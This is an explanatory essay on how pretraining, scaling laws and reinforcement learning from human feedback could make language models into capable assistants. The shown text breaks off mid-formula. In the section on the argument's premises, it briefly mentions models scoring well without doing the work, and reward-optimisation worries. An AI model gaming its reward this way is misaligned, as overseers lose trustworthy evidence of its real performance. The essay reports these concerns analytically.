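# Language models and reinforcement learning as a near-term route to powerful AI assistants

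## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned it. Many researchers expect these methods, or close relatives of them, to produce the first AI assistants that can take over long stretches of skilled computer work. Others, including some eminent ones, expect the methods to stall well before that point. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for claims of different strength.

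### The basic vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, software compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates a small change to each parameter that would reduce the error, makes all the changes together, and moves on to the next examples. Whatever the network can do after training comes from this repetition, since nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into the parameters.

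A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. The model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given all the tokens before it. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, trains the model on this prediction task and produces the base model.

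In reinforcement learning (RL), as the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes it, a system takes in the current state of an environment, generates probabilities for the possible actions, and takes one. A reward function scores the result, and training then adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that bring more reward more probable. The mapping from states to action probabilities is called the policy. A language model already has this form, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers can therefore begin RL with a pretrained model as the policy, and its first attempts will be sensible text instead of random keystrokes.

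An assistant is a model that responds to requests in ordinary language. An agent works in a loop, and *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes how a language model can come to run such a loop. Programs call other programs using text, which language models are good at, so a model can learn to write a call, read the result, and decide what to do next. For example, a model that makes arithmetic mistakes can call a calculator.

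A "powerful assistant" is a system that people can rely on to do most computer-based professional work lasting days or longer. A program that beats everyone at Go is too narrow to qualify. A chatbot that answers exam questions in a minute but can't stay on track through a week-long job doesn't qualify either, nor does an agent that finishes such a job only half the time, because its user has to check everything. The definition doesn't require a body or ability beyond that of good human professionals, whereas some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require much more. "Near-term" means roughly the ten years to 2036.

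### Three strengths of the claim

The boldest version, *scale alone*, is that current methods suffice if developers use more computation, more data and larger models. Gwern Branwen gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen argued that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can keep training larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

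A more modest version, *scale with additions*, allows for the kind of improvements the field makes every few years. Lazar had something like this in mind in 2024, when he expected further returns either from scaling up and improving existing methods or from combining them with other approaches to fill their known gaps. One such improvement is RL with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks whose results software can check, such as mathematics puzzles. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end review, excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), that it had become the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. It changed what the models could do considerably, but training still started from a pretrained language model, and the main change was where the reward came from.

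The weakest version of the claim, which even a sceptic can accept, is that language models are a *stepping stone* to something else. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicts that bigger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, but also says they might one day end up as sub-systems in an AGI.

The claim that the route is plausible and near-term requires only scale with additions. Scale alone is a stronger view than the case needs. If it is true, scale with additions is also true, with no additions required. If it is false, some additions are required. For example, proof that larger models had stopped gaining from more text would refute scale alone but leave open whether a new training stage could bring further gains. The stepping-stone view is too weak to support a near-term claim because it sets no date for the missing piece. It is about equally consistent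 with a powerful assistant arriving in 2029 or in 2090.

If "additions" can include every future breakthrough, no evidence could show the claim to be false. A reasonable test is whether the pretrained language model stays at the core and the new part fits into the existing training process or the software around the model. RL with verifiable rewards passes this test. A system that learned everything from its own experience, with no pretraining on text, would fail, even if it worked well. Some cases will remain hard to classify. An assistant might get better at a job over months by keeping good notes, which is plainly an addition, or through some new way of updating its parameters as it works, which is debatable.

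### Why reinforcement learning needed text

People had earlier hoped to build powerful AI using RL without a language model. Deep RL, which uses a neural network as the policy, had its famous successes in games. Agents learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game without human examples.

With *Universe* (2016), OpenAI tried to extend this to computers in general. *Universe* was a software platform on which an agent saw the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI meant it for "any task a human can complete with a computer", which is close to the definition of a powerful assistant above. The first release had 1,000 Flash games, Atari games, and 80 small browser exercises that ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program.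 One of the more realistic tasks was finding a flight on a booking site. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem.

After an hour of training, OpenAI's starter agent scored +17 at a very fast version of Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, where human players managed only −11. But OpenAI acknowledged that its agents began with no knowledge and acted at random, through tens of millions of trials, until something happened to bring a reward. That is workable in Pong, where points come every few seconds. If a web task needs ten correct clicks in a row, with twenty things to click on each time, random clicking succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts, and until it does there is no reward to learn from. OpenAI ran into browser tasks of this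 kind and solved some by having the agent first copy recordings of people. Rewards were also scarce because only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward function.

The project did not produce a general computer-using agent. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) explains why in terms of three components of RL: the algorithm, the environment, and the priors, or what the agent already knows when it starts. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms, and OpenAI's plan added environments. Yao argues that the priors were still missing, and that they turned out to come from pretraining on language, which had nothing to do with RL. OpenAI's engineers had seen in 2016 that their agents lacked knowledge of the world, but they expected a wide enough range of tasks to supply it.

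Yao had found that text alone was not quite enough either. In 2019 he built an agent for text-based games on top of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to new ones. He reasoned that people can play a new game tolerably at once because they can stop and think, for example, that a dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that there may be one in a locked chest. He therefore counts thinking as another kind of action. In classical RL theory this looks like a terrible idea. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars and the other is empty, a blind choice is worth $500,000 on average, but if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes, it is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there are endlessly many of them and none changes the world directly. Yao argues that a model with language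 pretraining can pick the useful thoughts because it has already seen similar ones in all sorts of settings.

He admits that he doesn't fully understand why this works, and his essay is a practitioner's retrospective, not an experiment. Computing power and network designs also changed enormously between 2016 and 2025, so the history can't show that knowledge from text accounts for all of the progress. It does show that talented, well-funded people failed at general computer use with RL from scratch, and that RL on top of language models went much further.

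### The first statements of the expectation

The expectation predates the systems. In November 2016, about two weeks before the Universe release, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote about what he called "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent, and thought that if it was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within ten to twenty years (2026 to 2036). Language models played no part in his argument. He expected developers to train the systems with RL, which worried him because RL optimises a reward that is easy to calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a reward.

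*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) supplied the historical argument. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, reviewed computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision and found the same pattern in each. Researchers built in human knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but progress levelled off and a more general method that used far more computation overtook theirs. He wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. People often cite the essay in favour of language models, although Sutton himself now doubts that they are the right approach. The essay itself asks for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered, and a model of human writing is arguably the second kind.

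Branwen wrote the year after, in response to GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. He explained this by arguing that prediction becomes harder to improve as it gets better. A model that can spell still has to learn to call Janelle "she" rather than "he", and then to keep track of which characters in a story are dead. The last small gains in accuracy, on this account, require something like reasoning. Branwen had not found this argument convincing before GPT-3, and he described two ways it might have failed. The necessary text might not have existed, or the models might have kept learning only surface detail. He also asked whether people would soon be discussing a far larger model, with images and video as well as text, as the backbone of an RL agent that worked on thousands of tasks such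 as coding. A note on that passage, dated October 2025, reads "Roughly, yes".

None of these three included the assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic started from the view that language models had become capable enough to justify work on a general-purpose text assistant that would be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They wrote fourteen fictional conversations with such an assistant, 4,600 words in all, and put them before the user's request. With this prompt alone, models of up to 52 billion parameters got better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless response, and the larger models improved more. The group did not think prompting would be enough, because a model that imitates an assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. They looked instead to RL with a learned model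 of human preferences as the reward, a method called RL from human feedback.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. The ingredients exist. Pretraining supplies broad knowledge, and RL can build on it.
2. More computation has made these systems better, in a predictable way.
3. Feedback can direct the resulting ability towards work that people want done.
4. Money and talent flow to this route, so its developers will probably find the additions it needs.

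Therefore scaled-up versions of current methods, with incremental additions, could plausibly yield powerful assistants in the near term.

The four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, because the gap between today's systems and ones that can reliably do a week of professional work may be too large or of the wrong kind. But each premise can be tested against evidence.

The first would be weakened most if the work required an ability that no variation on current methods provides. Learning on the job is the usual candidate. Yao points out that a software engineer gets faster as she comes to know a codebase, whereas an agent that solves many problems in the same codebase gains no such familiarity. AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel, and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress*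 that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. This is a fair objection to expecting a human-like learner very soon. It is a weaker objection to the claim about assistants, since a system trained in enough skills beforehand might do most of the work anyway.

The direct evidence for the second premise comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as computation, data and size grow. The premise would fail if the curves flattened or, less obviously, if error kept falling but the models didn't become more useful. Branwen calculated that about a thousand times GPT-3's computation would cut its prediction error by roughly another 30 percent. He wrote that he didn't know what abilities that would bring, and that as far as he knew nobody else did. Yao raises a related worry about tests, since AI had reached gold-medal level in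 mathematics and programming olympiads while the economy looked much the same. Success at long, messy jobs is therefore stronger evidence for the premise than another exam score.

Christiano's 2016 worry bears on the third premise. The premise gains support when training on some tasks improves performance on others that weren't rewarded. It loses support when models find ways to score well without doing the work, or when progress stays confined to tasks that software can mark. One reason for optimism, offered by Askell and colleagues, is that a model able to recognise good outcomes should find it easier to learn to produce them. This is much less clear for a month-long project, where even experts may disagree about whether the outcome is good.

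In 2020 Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, and he was wrong. By 2024 Lazar could point to billions in funding and the field's best researchers, all devoted to language model agents. This spending is weak evidence that the approach is right, because investors are looking at the same curves as everyone else and can be wrong together. It matters more because it helps the approach succeed. It pays for the computation in the second premise and for the search for additions, and it draws people away from rival approaches, so language models with RL could well produce powerful assistants first even if a better method exists. How long the spending can last depends partly on budgets, chip supply and electricity.

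## How does predicting text produce general ability?

Developers pretrain a model only to predict the next token, yet the base model gains some ability to recall facts, translate and write programs. The easiest way to see how is to follow a single training step and then ask what a model needs to predict well.

### One training step

Software first cuts a document into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 words and word fragments. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the Transformer, in which each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The feed-forward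 step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a final function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The software then looks at the token that really came next. Its measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, and the logarithm is natural. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each true token. A true token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Perplexity is exp(L), so "log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" are two names for the same number.

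Suppose a text begins "The doctor picked up" and continues with three tokens: "her", "phone" and a full stop. A model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.39. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which here is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

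The update to the parameters follows the gradient, which records for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly:

θ ← θ − η∇L

θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. After this update, "phone" is a little more probable in that context. But the same parameters also produce the predictions for every other text, so the update changes those too. A change that helps only with this sentence tends to get overwritten by later updates, while one that helps with many sentences gets reinforced. GPT-3 went through roughly 100,000 such updates, each on a batch of up to 3.2 million tokens.

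Developers judge the result on text they kept out of training. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) warns that a model tested on its own training data may score close to 1, the lowest possible perplexity, because it has memorised the passages. Even on fresh text, the score depends on how closely the text resembles the training data.

### What the next token depends on

Branwen argued that the last gains in prediction require something like reasoning. A model also needs facts to complete text such as "The capital of Mongolia is", and to complete "17 × 23 =" it needs either the memorised product or a way to multiply. Ilya Sutskever's favourite example is a detective novel whose last page reads "the murderer is", where guessing the next word well requires following the plot.

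Such examples show that knowledge and inference would help a model predict text, but not that training produces them. A model could instead guess the murderer by picking a character whose name comes up often but not too often.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. The researchers trained a GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It nearly always predicted legal moves. This held even when they removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and then tested the network on games that began that way, so it wasn't simply recalling games. They could also read the contents of each square from the network's internal vectors. When they altered those vectors as if a disc had changed colour, the predictions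 changed to suit the altered board. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce a working model of the situation behind the text. But Othello is much simpler than the world described on the web, so the result doesn't establish that a model trained on the whole web contains an equally tidy picture of everything.

GPT-3 provided a different sort of evidence in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and let the model continue the pattern. In this process, called in-context learning, the parameters don't change, and whatever the model picks up from the examples is lost when the text is gone. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got essentially all two-digit additions right and about 80 percent of three-digit ones, while a 13-billion-parameter version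 got only about half of the two-digit problems right. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found 17, far too few to explain the score.

Next-token prediction would favour the ability to learn a task from a few examples, because the web is full of glossaries, tables, quizzes and price lists whose first few entries show how the rest will go. A model that recognises the pattern quickly has a lower loss on the rest of the page. Training on enough of these pages gives it a lot of practice at working out what kind of task is in front of it.

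### Prediction as compression

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor, which he treats as equivalent to a predictor. The equivalence is exact, because arithmetic coding can store a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The three tokens about the doctor's phone, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, take 1, 3 and 2 bits, or 6 bits in all. Anyone with a copy of the same model can recover the text from those bits. The average loss, with logarithms to base 2, is therefore the size of the compressed file in bits per token.

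The argument from compression to intelligence is that data can be stored in less space once someone finds the regularity behind them. The rule for multiplication takes up far less space than a list of a million products of two numbers, and it also gives the products that aren't on the list. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says that better compression of the next token means better generalisation.

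The compression argument has two limits. First, it only works for text the model hasn't seen, because the compressed file leaves out the model itself, and a big enough model could store a great deal of text word for word. Second, a bit saved by guessing a programmer's indentation style counts as much as a bit saved by predicting the crucial step of a proof, although people care far more about the proof.

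### What a low loss doesn't guarantee

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, and some of what people write is false. A model that predicts posts on a flat-earth forum well has to assign high probability to false sentences. It may also have learned the earth's true shape, which it needs to predict geography textbooks. But pretraining doesn't reward it for answering like the textbook when a user asks a question in the style of the forum. The model needs further training to give true answers.

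Loss can be misleading even on tasks with clear right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a task in which a model must repeat a string of zeros and ones exactly. It proves that if a Transformer copies some indefinitely long string correctly and with certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. This happens because changing one symbol in a very long input hardly changes the network's output. Given a long row of zeros that ends in a one, for example, the model outputs all zeros. This mistake barely affects the average loss on a long string. If the model gave the correct last digit a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that digit would be 6.9, but over 1,000 digits it would add less than 0.01 to the mean. The proof covers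 models that always output their most probable token, and the group saw the same tendency in a small network trained on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Veličković and colleagues also separate accuracy from confidence. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer probability c, its loss is −a log c − (1−a) log(1−c). A model that is right 70 percent of the time and 70 percent confident has a loss of 0.61, while one that is right 80 percent of the time but 99 percent confident has a loss of 0.93. A developer who chose the model with the lower loss would pick the less accurate one. These results concern what *can* happen, and are most relevant to choices between similar models. They are not a reason to dismiss the large improvements between generations of models.

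Test scores are also imperfect evidence of understanding. In pretraining experiments, *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared the word frequencies of different training datasets with those of standard benchmarks. Models did better when the match was closer, even though the comparison ignores word order. Some of what looks like general ability may therefore be familiarity with the tests' vocabulary. But a closer match may also mean that the model has learned more about the subject, just as a student who has read more medical texts does better in a medical exam partly because she has learned some medicine.

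### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls predictably as model size, data and computation increase. When neither data nor computation was the bottleneck, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of the model cut the loss by about 5 percent. They found similar power laws for data and computation, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train a series of small models and use the results to forecast roughly how low the loss of a much larger one would be.

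Kaplan's group concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. The field followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind's considerably larger Gopher trained on the same number.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), showed that the advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

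L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. To test the formula, the group trained a new model, Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two models took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

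| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, with the floor of 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, but its additional text lowered it by almost 0.09. The net reduction is small, but it removes nearly a fifth of the loss above the floor. With 1.2 trillion tokens, which would have made the two models' computation equal, the formula still gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, so its slightly larger budget doesn't explain the improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

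Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), recovered the data points from one of the DeepMind paper's graphs and found that the formula's published constants fitted them poorly. The constants also conflicted with the paper's own recommendation of about twenty tokens per parameter. Their refit, which has a floor of 1.82 and different exponents, agrees with that recommendation. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla still ranks ahead, but by less. This is a reason not to read too much into the constants, especially the floor, because two fits to much the same data differ on the floor by 0.13, more than twice the difference between the two models.

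Newer work keeps the shape of the law and refits the numbers each time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) fitted a floor plus a power of computation to much smaller runs, and correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. Microsoft used the same form for the model it describes in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). According to reading notes on that work by jianyuh (2026), the developers train a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and fit

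L = A·C^−α + E

where C is the cost of training and E is the floor. They then check whether a proposed change to the design still helps higher up the ladder, since many tricks that work on small models fade on large ones. Computation is a convenient variable here because MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for any one token, which leaves it unclear what N should be. The ratio of twenty tokens per parameter has also lost its authority in practice. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that will serve a model to millions of people saves money by making it smaller and training it for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

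### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki. The essay is the best public evidence on how pretraining has progressed at a leading company. The figures below are log-perplexities, and the third column converts them to the probability the model typically gave the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

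| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | over 45% | "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | a run of groundbreaking results |
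| Forecast | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Progress was very uneven. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that pretraining runs did not grow during part of the flat period because chips were scarce and developers had found cheaper ways to improve models. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to automation of its own research.

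OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2023 and late 2025, and thezvi infers from the graph that almost all of this came from the training that follows pretraining. If the graph is right, a flat loss curve didn't mean that progress had stopped, and it would also have been wrong to conclude from those years that pretraining was finished.

The figures come from a single and rather peculiar test set. It is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it. Private code has an advantage, because public benchmarks tend to leak into training data in one form or another. But how well a model predicts code is only a rough guide to how well it predicts a novel or a legal contract, and Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He lists four further limits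 of the metric:

- Different companies use different test data and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the floor. Near it, the curve will seem to level off even if small gains in loss bring large gains in ability.

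Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. He also passes on a more specific concern about OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text as well as before. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat stretch may hide some progress. The change would not explain the later fall unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. A shift towards more code in the training data could explain some of that fall, since a model does better on test data that resemble its training data, but OpenAI's essay doesn't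 settle whether this shift happened.

PYMNTS, a business news site, reported doubts from two of OpenAI's rivals, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy, a point Veličković's group had made in February with its copying proof. Microsoft's reservation is milder than the news summary suggests. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, backed OpenAI's publication and reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers the two scores directly comparable because Microsoft has access to the test set and uses the same tokenizer. For companies that don't, he suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*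 had already compared base models this way on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics.

It is harder to show that a lower loss causes better mathematics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. But companies improve many things at once, and as thezvi points out, a lower loss and better mathematics would appear together even if the link between them were weak. Pachocki's essay also largely takes for granted that later training only draws out what pretraining put there, which is disputed. A comparison of base models with different losses after identical further training would help, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

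### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but users care about what the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic is an example.

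Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token this rises to 35 percent, and at 99 percent to 90 percent. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. When they switched to metrics that give partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, both all-or-nothing.

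Multiple-choice tests also distort measurements of progress. The score depends on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, so a model can become much better at predicting the right answer without scoring higher if its probability for a tempting wrong answer also rises.

This explains a good deal, but some evidence counts against it. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of different sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then climbed, even under continuous metrics. Branwen, in a comment on the discussion page *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, suggests how such sudden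 improvements could fit with a smooth loss curve. The overall loss may be the average of hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each with its own plateau and sudden improvement, so the individual jumps are not visible in the average.

The choice of metric also matters less to someone who wants to use the model. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. All-or-nothing scoring suits such jobs, and a jump in the score means people can delegate more. If a task has 1,000 steps and each must succeed, a model that is 99.9 percent reliable per step completes the task 37 percent of the time, while one that is 99.99 percent reliable completes it 90 percent of the time.

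Better metrics could make known abilities easier to predict, since researchers can track partial success in small models. They help less with abilities that nobody thought to test. Branwen admitted in 2020 that he couldn't say what a lower loss would bring, and that limitation remains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point about OpenAI's graph. In a remark quoted by thezvi, he said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. He proposes common limits on development partly because he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. He writes that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

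## How does reinforcement learning turn a text predictor into an assistant?

A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a question isn't always its answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows GPT-3's response to a prompt asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because such a request could easily be one line in a list of exercises on a web page. After further training, the model (now called InstructGPT) began its reply "People went to the moon".

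Before reinforcement learning, a language model often has the knowledge an assistant needs, so much of the work is getting it to use that knowledge reliably. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what a list in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one, but on repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time.

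### Imitating written answers

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. Ouyang's group at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others typed by customers into OpenAI's test interface.

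*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes some limits of imitation. Imitation uses the same loss as pretraining, which penalizes trivial errors as heavily as important ones, and it teaches the model to copy the poor answers in the data along with the good ones. Good examples are also expensive to produce for many tasks. Most people, for instance, can tell which of two summaries is better more quickly than they can write an excellent one.

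### Learning what people prefer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train on such judgements, though with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for RL. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight robotics tasks, even though ordinary RL used the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the method did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips without anyone having to write a formula for a good one. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

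The network that predicts people's choices is called a reward model. For a language model, it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The standard assumption is that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer about a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95 percent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

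Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is its score for the answer that the person preferred and r_l is its score for the other answer. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, in which case the update moves the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

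Ouyang's group collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts. To save time, they asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with 72 percent accuracy, and with about 70 percent accuracy for contractors whose judgements it hadn't been trained on. It therefore predicted a contractor's opinion roughly as well as another contractor would have, and it could score as many answers as the developers wanted.

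### Training against the reward model

In the RL stage, the language model writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. The software can't simply calculate how a small change to the parameters would change the score, because the model picks whole tokens at random, and a token can't change by a tiny amount. Policy-gradient methods get around this by changing how *probable* each answer is:

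∇J = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

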